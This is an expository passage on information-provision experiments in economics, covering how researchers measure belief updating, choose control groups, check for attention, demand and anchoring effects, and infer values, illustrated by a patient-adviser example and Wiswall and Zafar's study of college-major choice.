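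Haaland, König and colleagues (2024), in *Information Experiments*, name learning from stories as a promising area for research. Stories may hold people's attention better than statistics, but a story usually contains no number, so it is hard to say how much a reasonable person should change their beliefs after hearing it. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) avoids this problem by including clues that should not change beliefs at all. Participants follow a case with two suspects through ten rounds of clues, some of which mention neither suspect. The researchers tell participants that such a clue is equally probable whichever suspect is guilty, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and a Bayesian would not update. Another group gets the same story, but an explicit message that there is no information replaces each of these clues. If the first group's beliefs change after a clue that mentions neither suspect,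 the change cannot be a response to evidence.

Whatever its type, the information has to differ from what people already think. A forecast of 35 percent will not change the mind of someone who already believes 35 percent. But people may dismiss a figure that is too far from their own. Suppose someone who thinks a risk is 10 percent is told it is 30 percent and moves two fifths of the way, to 18 percent. If they were instead told 90 percent, and found this so implausible that they moved only a twentieth of the way, they would end at 14 percent, so the more extreme figure would have half the effect.

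Roth and Wohlfart chose forecasts from near the two ends of the range in a survey of professional forecasters run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The 35 percent forecast came from the most pessimistic of the 31 forecasters, and the 5 percent forecast was among the most optimistic. The median was 15 percent. Respondents were far more pessimistic, with an average prior of 41 percent, so even the 35 percent forecast was good news for a typical respondent. Using extreme forecasts created a large difference between the groups while still telling respondents truthfully what one expert thought. An adviser could not defend giving a patient only an extreme forecast, because the patient would be entitled to hear that most experts disagreed.

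How much people revise their beliefs depends partly on the source of the information. Korlyakova found that people revised their beliefs about ethnic discrimination more when the information came from experts than when it came from ordinary people. Rafkin and colleagues reminded some participants that the government had been inconsistent about the coronavirus epidemic, and those participants then revised their beliefs about deaths less. People also adjust for perceived bias, for example by correcting a government's inflation figures if they think it understates inflation. Roth and Wohlfart told each group that its forecast came from a financial services provider that regularly took part in the Philadelphia survey, so trust in the source should not have differed between the groups. Haaland and colleagues recommend asking people at the end how credible and accurate they found the information.

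### Choosing a comparison group

The researcher can compare people who receive information with a *passive control group*, which receives none, or with an *active control group*, which receives different information on the same subject. Roth and Wohlfart use an active design, in which each group receives one of two forecasts and serves as the control for the other group.

An experiment with a passive control group, which hears no forecast, is informative mainly about people whose initial beliefs were badly wrong. Suppose everyone moves 32 percent of the way towards any forecast they hear. Someone who starts at 35 percent and hears 35 percent stays there, as they would have in the control group, so the treatment can't show how their choices depend on their beliefs. If they had heard 5 percent, they would have moved to 25.4 percent. An active design gives one group the 35 percent forecast and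 the other the 5 percent forecast. This creates a difference in beliefs of 0.32 × (35 − 5) = 9.6 percentage points for every prior, so the design also changes the beliefs of people who were nearly right at the start.

Receiving information can also draw people's attention to the subject, make them feel more certain, or annoy them by showing that they were wrong. In an active design, these effects are roughly the same in both groups, so they should cancel out when the groups are compared.

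A passive control group is still better for some purposes. A health service deciding whether to send out a leaflet needs to compare people who get it with people who do not. The control group also shows how beliefs and choices are related when no one intervenes. The analysis requires care, because some common estimators for this design can give negative weight to some people's responses (Vilfort and Zhang, 2023, *Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments*).

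Sometimes only one true figure exists, as is usually the case for a patient's adviser, so an active design would require giving the control group a false one. The researcher can instead tell people that a message may be wrong. For example, people are told that they will learn the truth about a yes-or-no fact with probability 0.8 and will otherwise hear the opposite. The message is then as strong as a positive result in the patients' test, and the researcher knows exactly how a Bayesian should respond. Haaland and colleagues warn that people find such messages artificial and can more easily dismiss bad news when it may be wrong. They also note that researchers mostly use these treatments to study biased reasoning, and less often to measure how beliefs affect behaviour.

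### Measuring how far beliefs move

After the treatment, the researcher asks for the belief again. The *learning rate*, k, is the weight that a person puts on the new information:

posterior = (1 − k) × prior + k × signal

and so

k = (posterior − prior) / (signal − prior).

Suppose a patient thinks the chance of an illness is 10 percent, hears an expert estimate of 30 percent and then reports 18 percent. The belief moved 8 points out of a possible 20, so the rate k is 8/20 = 0.4. The rate would be 0 if the patient ignored the estimate and 1 if the patient adopted it.

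Bayes' rule gives a weighted average if the patient treats both figures as estimates based on experience. Suppose the patient's own estimate carries as much information as 60 past cases, 6 of which had the illness, and the expert's carries as much as 40 cases, 12 of which did. Pooling them gives 18 in 100. If the patient's estimate had been based on only 15 cases, k, the weight on the expert's figure, would be 40/55, or about 0.73. A test result moves everyone's odds in the same direction, but an expert's estimate of 30 percent should raise the estimate of this patient, who started at 10 percent, and lower that of a patient who started at 50.

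The learning rate matters for inferring values. If this patient is exactly undecided about treatment, R is 1, and a belief of 18 percent implies that the patient weights the gain about 4.6 times as heavily as the loss (0.82/0.18). An adviser who assumed that the patient had adopted 30 percent as their belief would calculate about 2.3 (0.7/0.3), roughly half the correct ratio.

One person's two answers may differ for reasons that have nothing to do with the information. People think harder the second time, or correct a typing mistake. With a passive control group, researchers allow for this by estimating

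change in belief = β0 + β1 × treated × gap + β2 × treated + β3 × gap + error,

where "treated" is 1 for people who received the information and 0 for the rest, and "gap" is the signal minus the prior. The control group never hears the signal, but the researcher can still calculate its gap. If the control group closes a tenth of the gap by itself (β3 = 0.1) and the treated group closes half of it, the learning rate is the difference, β1 = 0.4. The coefficient β2 captures any shift from the treatment that is the same for everyone, whatever their prior.

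An active design allows a simpler calculation of the learning rate. Roth and Wohlfart found an average posterior of 34.3 percent among people given a forecast of 35 percent, and 24.3 percent among those given a forecast of 5 percent. A 30-point difference in forecasts therefore led to a 10-point difference in average posteriors, a learning rate of about a third. Their regression, which controls for each person's prior and background, gives 0.32.

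Their figures also show why a comparison group is necessary. Among people who heard the 35 percent forecast, the average belief fell from about 41 percent to 34.3 percent, which is below the forecast. Applying the formula to that group alone would give a learning rate above 1, while applying it to the other group alone would give about 0.46. Both groups ended roughly five points lower than a rate of 0.32 predicts. Whatever caused this extra fall affected both groups about equally, so comparing them removes it.

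When researchers ask the same question twice, people may repeat their first answer to seem consistent, or the number they have just read may stick in their minds. Roth and Wohlfart asked other questions for about ten minutes before repeating the original one. They also included verbal questions, which a remembered number cannot distort in the same way. In their study, asking for the prior made no significant difference to the average learning rate. Researchers also have to check that people are not just giving the answer they think is expected, and that the information has not changed other beliefs.

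### What a low learning rate can mean

A low rate may be reasonable, because someone who already knows a lot should not change their estimate much after seeing one forecast. Roth and Wohlfart found a rate of about 0.25 among people who were sure of their prior, compared with 0.40 among the rest. Bayes' rule predicts a difference in this direction, but confidence was not assigned at random, so the two groups may also differ in other ways.

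People may also accept a general fact but doubt that it applies to them. When Wiswall and Zafar told students the average earnings of graduates in different subjects, the learning rate for the students' own expected earnings was only 0.08. Bottan and Perez-Truglia gave people figures tailored to their own income and found a rate of 0.87 for beliefs about where they would rank among earners in a particular city. These studies differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that researchers should ask people for their beliefs about both the statistic itself and their own case.

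People may also update little because the information isn't what they wanted to know. *Self-selection of Information and Belief Update* (2025) describes an experiment in Taiwan in which people chose which information about COVID-19 vaccines they would like to see. The researchers then ignored those choices and assigned information at random. Beliefs responded more strongly when people happened to receive something they had chosen, even after the researchers accounted for how far it disagreed with their earlier view. A low updating rate in an ordinary experiment, where nobody chooses, may therefore understate how much people learn from information they look up themselves.

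Distrust, inattention and misunderstanding also produce low rates, as does averaging across people who respond differently. An average of 0.4 could mean that everyone moved two fifths of the way to the figure they were given, or that two fifths of people adopted it and the rest ignored it. Among Roth and Wohlfart's respondents, 11.5 percent of those who heard the low forecast and 19.5 percent of those who heard the high one did not change their answer at all, and others overshot the forecast or moved away from it. The distinction matters for inferring values, because someone who did not change their belief has no reason to change their choice. Questions about confidence, trust and what people remember of the information can help separate these explanations.

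### How long the effects last

Researchers often repeat the questions one to eight weeks later. A number that merely stuck in someone's mind should have faded by then, so a difference that remains is better evidence that beliefs really changed. A longer wait is a stricter test but loses more respondents. The table gives some of the learning rates that Haaland and colleagues collected.

| Belief | Information | Learning rate at first | Learning rate later |
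|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of a US recession | One professional forecast | 0.32 | 0.13 after two weeks |
| Own earnings rank in a city | Statistics tailored to own income | 0.87 | 0.63 after five weeks |
| Ratio of government debt to GDP | The actual figure | 0.62 | 0.21 after four weeks |
| Growth in house prices | Past growth | 0.18 | 0.13 after two months |
| Inflation, as expected by firms | Professional forecast or central bank target | 0.66 | 0 after six months |

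A change in beliefs can be sincere and still fade, because people forget and also learn other things. Among the 737 respondents whom Roth and Wohlfart reached again after two weeks, the difference between the groups fell from 10.9 percentage points to 3.9. Of these respondents, 65 percent said they had followed economic news in the meantime. If everyone had since seen the same conclusive evidence, the two groups would have agreed again, however sincerely they had believed their earlier forecasts. A researcher who observes a choice two weeks after the treatment should therefore compare it with the beliefs people hold at that point.

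### How many people to recruit

Information usually changes beliefs more than it changes choices or attitudes. Alesina and colleagues raised people's estimate of the chance that a child born into the poorest fifth would stay there by 9.7 percentage points, but found almost no average effect on the policies they supported. In an experiment by Haaland and Roth the two effects were closer. Evidence that low-skilled immigration does not harm the labour market made people 17 percent of a standard deviation more optimistic about its effects, and 14 percent of a standard deviation more favourable towards it. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary between people.)

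Because effects on choices are often small or absent, a study has to be large enough for a finding of no effect to mean something. Haaland and colleagues recommend at least an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 15 percent of a standard deviation. The usual formula for two equal groups and a 5 percent significance level is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.15²,

or about 700 people in each group. If 30 percent are likely to drop out before a follow-up, the study needs to start with 1,000 in each.

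By this standard, Roth and Wohlfart's groups of 569 and 555 were somewhat small. Hearing the pessimistic forecast lowered people's view of their household's financial prospects by about 13 percent of a standard deviation. This was statistically significant, but a study that size would detect such an effect only a little more than half the time. The required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so if the learning rate is half what researchers expected, and choices respond in proportion to beliefs, they need four times as many people. A small pilot study that measures only the learning rate could show whether people believe the information before researchers run a large experiment.

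The calculation assumes that the researcher fixes the groups in advance. *Active Inference with People* (2026) proposes choosing each participant's treatments in real time, based on what the researcher expects to learn from each treatment and how well it seems to work. The choice can depend on the participant's education, for instance, if a treatment reveals more about some people than about others. This approach is useful for finding a good message among many candidates. A comparison of two forecasts is easier to analyse with fixed groups, because nobody's treatment depends on how earlier participants responded.

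## Checking that the information changed beliefs and nothing else

Random assignment shows that the information caused a difference between the groups' choices, but not how. To infer values from that difference, a researcher has to assume that the information affected choices only by changing the measured belief, an assumption statisticians call an *exclusion restriction*. For the patient, this means that hearing the adviser's figure may change p but not a or b.

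An adviser can check this by measuring both the belief and R before and after the message. R equals the odds of illness times a/b, so R and the odds should change by the same factor. Suppose the patient's belief rises from 0.2 to 0.5, which multiplies the odds by four, but R rises sixfold. Something other than the measured belief has multiplied R by 1.5. It could be a shift of attention, a wish to please the adviser, a misreported belief or a real change in what the patient wants, and each needs its own test.

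### Attention

A message about the chance of illness draws the patient's attention to illness, and perhaps away from side effects. Conlon (2025), in *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference*, measured how much such shifts in attention can matter. In Conlon's model, how strongly people's choices respond to a feature of an option depends on how much they value the feature, how accurately they know it and how much attention they pay to it, so we can't separate the three by observing a choice alone.

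Conlon therefore fixed the values and checked whether participants knew them. Nearly 600 people each made 80 choices between two options that paid small bonuses. One option offered a sum of money and a lottery. The other consisted of three kinds of coin and three coloured boxes, all with definite cash values, so ten cents from a box was worth the same as ten cents from a coin. Participants nevertheless responded about twice as strongly to the coins as to the boxes. The pattern was similar among the 74 percent who could state every value correctly.

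Some participants then saw reminders, for example that 12 pennies add 12 cents. They knew that the subject of the reminder was random and that most of them had nothing to learn from it. They still became 69 percent more responsive to the feature it described and about 10 percent less responsive to the others. The reminders also made the option slightly more popular, although they were not good news on average. This suggests that people had been ignoring some features rather than assuming a typical value for them.

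This kind of neglect can reverse the apparent effect of news. On average, participants thought they had a 27 percent chance of winning the lottery, when the true chance was about 10 percent. Telling them the true chance raised the lottery option's share of choices by 5.1 percentage points compared with participants who heard nothing, even though the news should have made the option less attractive. A reminder that mentioned the lottery without the odds raised the share by 9.1 points. The bad news itself therefore lowered the share by about 4 points, but the extra attention raised it by more. A researcher who compared only informed and uninformed participants would have concluded that people preferred worse odds.

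An active control group prevents this reversal because both groups read about the same feature, but the estimate can still be far too large or too small. Values are meaningful only as ratios, such as a/b, and the message draws attention to one of the two features being compared. Conlon's participants should have valued the boxes at 100 percent of the coins, but their choices implied 31 percent when the reminders described a coin and 147 percent when the reminders described a box.

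Conlon addresses this by running two active experiments in parallel, each giving information about a different feature, and comparing how strongly people respond to each feature while reading about it. The resulting estimate came within 11 percent of the true ratio. For the patients, one experiment would vary the stated chance of illness and the other the stated chance of side effects. The method assumes that both messages attract equal attention, which Conlon could verify only because the cash values were known. People facing one serious medical decision may overlook less than people clicking through 80 small ones, so the distortions could be smaller in a clinic. An adviser can roughly gauge their size by adding a group that reads about the illness without seeing any figure, as Conlon did with the lottery.

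### Pleasing the researcher

People may guess what the researcher hopes to find and act accordingly. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, measure this tendency by inducing it deliberately. The researchers tell some participants that they expect people who see these instructions to give, invest or work more than they normally would, and tell others that they expect less. If these *demand treatments* are stronger than the hints in an ordinary experiment, the average choice without any pressure lies between the averages of the two groups.

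Across 11 standard tasks and about 19,000 participants, responses to these statements averaged 0.13 standard deviations and ranged from almost nothing to 0.29. When the researchers used a stronger version, telling participants they would be doing them a favour, responses averaged 0.6 standard deviations and reached 1.06. The method fails if many people do the opposite of what the researcher wants, but few seem to. In their *Online Appendix*, de Quidt and colleagues count 180 of 266 people in a giving task as complying with a push to give more and 7 as defying it.

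De Quidt and colleagues conclude that participants' wish to please the experimenter probably has only modest effects in typical experiments. This is less reassuring for information experiments, because the information's effects on choices are often just as small. For example, Roth and Wohlfart's pessimistic forecast changed people's view of their household finances by about as much. However, a wish to please biases a comparison only if it affects the two groups differently.

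A researcher can put limits on that bias by using both demand treatments in both groups. Suppose the control group spends an average of $40 after a downward push and $44 after an upward push, while the informed group spends $50 and $54. The true effect of the information is at least $6 (50 − 44) and at most $14 (54 − 40). De Quidt and colleagues used this method to study the effect of performance pay on effort. With the weak treatments, the gap between the limits was about 11 percent of the estimated effect. Even with the strong treatments, the bias could not account for the whole effect.

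Answers to the belief question need the same scrutiny as the choice. If patient B politely repeats the adviser's figure of 0.5 but still believes 0.2, R stays at 1. The adviser then wrongly concludes that B weighs gain and loss equally, when B cares four times as much about the gain as about the loss.

Haaland and Roth developed a disguised follow-up survey to deal with this. They contact the same people again for what looks like an unrelated study, with a different consent form and layout, and give no new information. Respondents who do not see the connection have no reason to give the answers that the researchers seemed to want after the earlier message. If the groups no longer make different choices, researchers can ask about the belief again to see whether respondents have forgotten the message. Researchers can also observe decisions with real consequences because, as Haaland and colleagues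 point out, few people would rearrange their investments to please a researcher.

### Anchoring, related beliefs and mood

A number that people have just read can pull their next numerical answer towards it, even if the number is irrelevant. Researchers can measure this *anchoring* by giving another group an irrelevant number, as Coibion and co-authors did. Suppose patients read that 30 percent of people with their symptoms have an illness, and their average estimate of their own chance of having it rises from 10 to 18 percent. Another group reads that 30 percent of the clinic's patients arrive by bus, and its average estimate rises from 10 to 12 percent. Anchoring then accounts for about 2 of the 8 points.

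Anchoring is most misleading when the choice is also a number, such as the most a patient would pay for treatment. The anchor can then move both the stated belief and the choice, so that it looks as if one caused the other. A yes-or-no choice avoids this, as does asking for the belief on a different scale, such as cases per thousand.

*Cross-learning* is a change in beliefs about matters the information did not cover. Haaland and Roth told people about immigration's effects on the labour market, but someone who hears this may also revise their view of what immigrants cost the public budget. If that person then supports more immigration, the researcher cannot tell how much of the change comes from concern about jobs. Chopra and co-authors found that people given information about the housing market also changed their expectations of inflation.

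Cross-learning can make a change in beliefs look like a fact about values. Suppose patient B hears that half of people with these symptoms have the illness, and reasons that anything so common must be milder than B had feared. B's p rises from 0.2 to 0.5, but a falls from 4b to 2b, so R is 2 instead of 4. The adviser wrongly concludes that B has always cared twice as much about the gain as about the loss and used to put the chance of illness at one third. In fact, B wants to avoid a severe illness as much as before, and a fell because B now expects a milder one.

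An active control group does not solve this problem, because people who hear different figures may also draw different conclusions about other things. The researcher can ask about the related beliefs that seem most likely to change, or give both groups the same facts about them. For example, the adviser could tell every patient how severe the illness usually is. Haaland and colleagues warn that such additions may distract from the main information. In a further experiment, Chopra and co-authors instead randomly varied whether they attributed a house-price forecast mainly to supply or to demand. The explanation limits what else people can infer, because a shortage of homes is weaker evidence about the rest of the economy than a surge in buyers is.

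Bad news can also frighten people, and fear may change their choices directly. An active control group removes the effect of receiving news at all, but one group may still get worse news than the other. Researchers can check for this by offering everyone a small gamble with stated odds, unrelated to the news. If patients who get the worse news also become more cautious about the gamble, the message has changed more than their belief about the illness.

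### When people value the belief itself

Some people want to believe that they are healthy whether or not they are. *Can Anticipatory Feelings Explain Anomalous Choices of Information Sources?* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2004) cites a 1998 study in which 46 percent of people who had given blood for a test of their genetic susceptibility to breast cancer refused to hear the results. Economists say that such people have *belief-dependent preferences*, meaning that news makes them better or worse off even if it does not affect anything they do.

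Eliaz and Spiegler prove that if people apply Bayes' rule, the tests they take do not reveal which beliefs they enjoy. Suppose Carol and Dan each think they have a 50 percent chance of being ill. Carol's enjoyment of believing that she is ill with probability p is −p², so she is happiest when sure that she is healthy. Dan's is 2p − p², so he is happiest when sure that he is ill, perhaps because an illness would explain years of symptoms.

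Without a test, Carol's enjoyment is −0.25. A perfect test would give her 0 or −1 with equal probability, an average of −0.5. Dan's enjoyment is 0.75 without the test and averages 0.5 with it. Both lose 0.25 on average by taking the test, so both refuse it, and they would agree about any other test too. Their enjoyment differs only by 2p, and a Bayesian's average belief after a test equals the belief before it, so this difference never affects whether a test is worth taking.

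Salonia (2025), in *Identifying Belief-dependent Preferences*, avoids this problem by dropping the assumption that people apply Bayes' rule. If they distort news in the direction they like, their updated beliefs no longer average out to their prior beliefs, and their choices can reveal which beliefs they prefer. The theory uses choices between *contingent menus*, which determine what options a person will have later in each state of the world. Seeing which options are available is therefore news about the state. For example, an investor who opens a banking app learns how the market is doing and can then invest or withdraw money. If she leaves the app closed, she gets neither the news nor those options.

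In Salonia's model, a person chooses a contingent menu and later picks from the options that have become available. They pick the option that maximises a weighted average of two expected utilities, one based on the Bayesian belief and the other on the belief they would like to hold (the distorted posterior), and they know in advance that they will do so. Salonia proves that if a person's choices between contingent menus meet certain conditions, those choices identify the person's prior, their tastes for outcomes and beliefs, their distorted posterior and the weight they give it.

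Salonia sketches how an experiment might use this. A donor with $10 decides how much to give without knowing what share will reach the recipient, and enjoys thinking about what the recipient gets. With the utility function in Salonia's example, the best gift is 10 − 1/e dollars, where e is the share the donor expects to arrive. A donor who expects half to arrive gives $8, and one who expects all of it to arrive gives $9. The experimenter offers evidence about the share and lets the donor commit beforehand to a gift for each possible result. A donor who wants the evidence but prefers to commit beforehand expects to read too much good news into it. An adviser could similarly let a patient choose, before a test, between fixing what to do after each result and deciding later.

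This kind of distortion also makes values harder to calculate. Suppose a patient with a/b = 4 should believe p is 0.5 after some news but settles on 0.2, and gives the two beliefs equal weight when choosing. If the patient's utilities for the treatment itself do not depend on belief, the patient chooses as if p were 0.35, and R is about 2.2. An adviser would calculate a/b as 8.6 using the reported belief of 0.2, or 2.2 using 0.5.

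Salonia's method works only for people who foresee their own distortion, because anyone else has no reason to commit. Some evidence suggests that most people whose plans change over time are at least partly aware of it. The economist Kozakiewicz tests for distortion more directly. Participants took an IQ test and estimated how well they had done. A control condition used the same information about the same question. Kozakiewicz concludes that people respond unevenly to good and bad news because of the immediate pleasure of holding a belief.

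### When people doubt the source

A patient who hardly reacts to bad news may be protecting a cherished belief or may distrust the adviser, and it is hard to tell which. Any experiment on updating also tests what participants assume about the experiment. In *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, Shmaya and Yariv (2016) prove that if those assumptions are unrestricted, any behaviour is consistent with standard updating, even behaviour that looks like overconfidence or stubbornness.

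For example, patient B's belief about the illness should move from 0.2 to 0.5 after a positive result on the test that detects 80 percent of illnesses, and to about 0.06 after a negative one. Suppose it moves only to 0.3 after a positive result and 0.15 after a negative one. Bayes' rule requires these smaller changes if B thinks the test comes back positive for 50 percent of the ill and 29 percent of the healthy, but they could also be mistaken for stubbornness, because the researcher observes B's beliefs about the illness and not about the test.

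With two states, a version of Shmaya and Yariv's result shows that Bayesian updating can always explain the change in beliefs if the prior lies between the lowest and highest posteriors. *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2021) shows that even this condition depends on assuming that people expect only the signals that can really occur. Roth and Wohlfart's respondents put the risk of recession at 41 percent on average, and their average belief fell whichever forecast they heard. A Bayesian could respond this way if they had thought a much gloomier forecast was also possible. Without the assumption, Molavi finds that when there are finitely many states, Bayes' rule excludes almost nothing except coming to believe something one had given zero probability.

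Standard updating becomes testable again when the experiment restricts what participants can assume. Shmaya and Yariv suggest generating the information during the experiment. If participants watch someone draw a ball from an urn whose contents they have seen, they have little room to reinterpret the evidence.

Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, propose a way to detect distrust. Someone who fully trusts a source should respond only to a signal's likelihood ratio. Someone with doubts should respond less when the signal is rare, because a rare signal makes an error or a lie more plausible. Their example is a text message asking for money. Suppose a relative sends one with probability 2/3 when in need and 1/3 otherwise. For an acquaintance, the probabilities are 0.0002 and 0.0001. The likelihood ratio is 2 in both cases. But if there is a 1 percent chance that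 the sender is a scammer who always asks for money, the ratio falls only to 1.97 for the relative but to 1.01 for the acquaintance.

A researcher could make the same comparison with two medical tests, one that is positive for 80 percent of ill people and 20 percent of healthy people, and another that is positive for 8 percent of ill people and 2 percent of healthy people. A positive result from either test should have the same effect on a patient who trusts it completely. Such trust seems to be unusual. Noor and Yang cite an experiment by Hu in which 95 percent of participants behaved as if they were not fully confident in the information. People may also miss or misread signals. Participants in an experiment by Chen Li and co-authors (2017) acted as if they had missed 65 percent of the signals they received and misread 17 percent of those that contradicted their prior beliefs.

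An adviser who only wants to know a/b need not explain why the patient updated so little, as long as the patient reports the new belief accurately. Distrust becomes a problem when it extends to other matters. For example, a patient who suspects the adviser is trying to sell the treatment may also stop believing what the adviser said about side effects, which raises b.

### When the message changes what people want

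A message can also change values permanently. Suppose patient A, who starts with p = 0.5 and a = b, hears that the chance of illness is 0.6. The adviser also describes the illness so vividly that A comes to care twice as much about avoiding its effects. R rises from 1 to 3. If the adviser assumes that A's values are fixed and does not ask for A's new belief, the adviser will conclude that A now puts the chance of illness at 0.75. Waiting a few weeks would not correct the mistake, because a change in values can last as long as a change in beliefs.

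Withdrawing the information is more revealing. Suppose the adviser tells A that the figure of 0.6 actually applied to a different group of patients. If only A's belief had changed, it should return to 0.5 and R to 1. If A's values have changed too, the belief returns to 0.5 but R falls only to 2. The adviser has to measure the belief again, because people may go on believing a figure after its source withdraws it. Goncalves, Libgober and Willis (2025) study retractions experimentally, in a paper previously titled *Learning versus Unlearning*.

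Even if the belief returns to what it was and the choice does not, A's values may not have changed. A may still be paying more attention to the illness, may have learned something else from the conversation that the adviser did not retract, or may want to appear consistent. If both return, a lasting change in values is unlikely, but the news could have caused a temporary change in mood that ended with the retraction. The retraction also has to be honest. A researcher can arrange this by warning people at the start that a computer may have picked their figure at random, and telling them later whether it did.

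### Checks in order of cost

The order below is approximate. The numbers of people are based on groups of 700, which is enough to detect an effect of 15 percent of a standard deviation.

| Check | Extra cost | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the change in R with the change in the odds | None, if the study measures both before and after | They change by different factors |
| Ask what people think the study is for and whether they trust the source | Two questions | The groups guess different purposes, or many people distrust the figure |
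| Ask about related beliefs, and ask for the main belief on a second scale | A few questions | Related beliefs also differ between the groups, or the main difference disappears on the second scale |
| Offer an unrelated gamble with stated odds | One small choice | The groups choose differently |
| Add a group that reads about the subject without a figure | 700 people | Choices change anyway |
| Add a group that sees an irrelevant number | 700 people | Beliefs move towards the number |
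| Run a disguised follow-up | A second survey of everyone | The groups still differ in beliefs but not in choices |
| Run a parallel active experiment on a second feature | 1,400 people | The estimated ratio of values differs from the one in the original experiment |
| Use weak demand treatments in both groups | 2,800 people | The possible range of the effect includes zero |
| Withdraw the information and measure again | A design with an honest retraction, and another round of questions | The belief returns but the choice does not |
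| Offer contingent menus | A specialised experiment with many choices per person | People want the news but prefer to commit to a response beforehand |

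## Estimating how much of a choice comes from values

An adviser who knows what a patient believes can work out one ratio, a/b, from one decision. Economists more often want to know how a group of people weigh the features of a choice. Wiswall and Zafar (2015), in *Determinants of College Major Choice*, studied how much students' choice of college major depends on expected earnings and how much on liking the subject. They recorded students' beliefs and intended choices, told them what graduates earn, and asked the same questions again.

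### What the students believed

According to the 2014 working version, Wiswall and Zafar surveyed 501 undergraduates at New York University in May and June 2010 and analysed the answers of 488. The students were able, averaging 700 out of 800 on the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college entrance test. The survey sorted majors into four groups and added a fifth option, never graduating. For each option, students gave the percent chance that it would be their outcome and the amount they expected to earn at several ages. They also estimated their ability rank, how much they would work, their chance of marrying and what a spouse might earn. They then saw official figures on the earnings and employment of Americans aged 30, and a few minutes later answered the questions about themselves again.

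Many of the students had been badly wrong about earnings. On average they thought women with economics or business degrees earned $79,600 at age 30, when the true figure was $60,730. For women with engineering or computing degrees, the median answer was 10 percent too low, but a tenth of the students guessed at least 33 percent too high and another tenth guessed at least 47 percent too low.

After seeing the figures, students lowered their own expected earnings in economics or business by an average of 12 percent and raised their expected earnings without a degree by 33 percent. About a third did not change their estimated chance of choosing each major. Across the whole sample, the average chance of choosing humanities (a group that included most social sciences) fell from 42.6 to 38.7 percent, and the average chance of choosing engineering or computing rose from 6.7 to 9 percent.

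### Why comparing students overstates the role of money

The simplest way to estimate how much money matters is to compare students with each other. Before they saw the figures, students who expected to earn 1 percent more in a major, relative to humanities, had 1.6 percent higher odds of choosing it. This large difference may not be due to money alone. A student who likes economics may also expect to earn more in it, perhaps because she is good at it or has read about the careers it leads to. Some of the apparent effect of money would then be the effect of liking the subject.

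Asking students about their beliefs in more detail would not show how much of their choice of major comes from values. Wiswall and Zafar point out that the first round of answers also fits a model in which earnings and ability have no effect, as long as the model lets each student have their own taste for each major.

They compare each student's answers with the same student's answers from a few minutes earlier. A student's liking for economics is unlikely to change in that time, so it should affect both answers equally and drop out when the researcher subtracts one from the other. Estimated this way, a 1 percent rise in relative expected earnings raises the odds by only 0.15 percent, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Leaving out cases in which students revised their expected earnings by more than $50,000 raises the estimate to 0.275 percent, still far below 1.6.

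### One student's answers, before and after

A hypothetical student, Erin, illustrates how the subtraction works. She is choosing between economics and one alternative. At first she expects to earn $60,000 a year with economics and $80,000 with the alternative, and she puts her chance of choosing economics at 30 percent. After seeing the official figures, she expects $75,000 with economics and raises that chance to 36 percent, while her expectation for the alternative stays the same.

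Erin gives a chance instead of a definite answer because something may still change her mind, such as a dull lecturer or a good internship. The *logit* model, which economists commonly use for such choices, treats these events as random additions to the value of each option. If the additions follow a particular distribution, the logarithm of the odds equals the difference in value between the two options:

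log-odds of economics = w × ln(earnings in economics / earnings in the alternative) + t.

Here w is the weight Erin gives to earnings, and t is her taste for economics compared with the alternative. Her two answers give two equations:

ln(0.30/0.70) = −0.847 = w × ln(60/80) + t

ln(0.36/0.64) = −0.575 = w × ln(75/80) + t.

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes t and leaves 0.272 = 0.223w, so w is about 1.22. Substituting this into either equation gives t as about −0.50. If both options paid the same, only t would remain, and Erin's chance of choosing economics would be about 38 percent. Her original log-odds of −0.85 consist of −0.35 from expected earnings and −0.50 from taste, so taste accounts for nearly three fifths of her initial reluctance.

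Suppose that another student, Fay, cares as much about money as Erin but likes economics more. She expected $75,000 with economics from the start and, like Erin, expects $80,000 with the alternative. She puts her chance of choosing economics at 60 percent. A researcher who compared the two students' first answers would divide the 1.25 difference in log-odds by the same 0.223 and get a weight of 5.6, more than four times the true one.

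### What the calculation assumes

Two answers from one student are just enough to solve for two unknowns, so there is no extra answer that could reveal a mistake. If Erin had rounded 36 percent to 35, w would have come out at 1.02 instead of 1.22. Researchers therefore pool many students' answers so that such errors average out.

Answers of 0 and 100 percent cause more trouble, because their log-odds are infinite. Before the information, 36 percent of the students gave one of these answers for economics or business, and 54 percent did for engineering or computing. Wiswall and Zafar replace 0 with 0.1 percent and 100 with 99.9 percent. If someone in Erin's position moved from 0 to 2 percent, the log-odds would then change by 3.0, eleven times as much as for a move from 30 to 36 percent. Students who had nearly ruled a major out can therefore have a large influence on the result.

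The calculation also assumes that a given percentage rise in earnings matters equally at any level of pay, and that Erin's reported chances follow the logit model. Above all, it assumes that t stays the same. The term t covers her liking for the subject and everything else about economics that the survey does not measure. If the official figures also convinced her that economists have interesting jobs, the researcher would mistake the effect of that belief for an effect of pay.

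Something like this happened in the study, where the figures covered only pay and employment, yet students also raised their own ability ranking in engineering or computing by an average of 11 places out of 100, compared with 3 in humanities. Because Wiswall and Zafar had asked about ability, they could allow for the change. Pay was also not the only influence, since students on average moved away from humanities even though they slightly raised their expected earnings there and lowered them in business. The estimates allow for this by giving each major its own average shift, so the effect of earnings comes from comparing students who revised their earnings expectations by different amounts.

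### How much is taste

Wiswall and Zafar also fitted a fuller model that includes ability, working hours, marriage and uncertainty about earnings over a lifetime. In that model, raising a student's expected earnings in a major by 1 percent in every year increases the chance of graduating in it by only about 0.04 to 0.06 percent. A version that uses only the first round of answers gives an increase of 0.3 to 0.5 percent.

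The low figures depend partly on how much students dislike risk. Doubling a student's income is estimated to make an extra dollar worth only about a thirtieth as much to them, which implies an aversion to risk at the high end of earlier findings. A version of the model in which students don't mind risk gives responses of 0.5 to 1.1 percent. A researcher who asks students only what they expect to earn on average, and not how uncertain they are, could therefore misjudge how much money matters.

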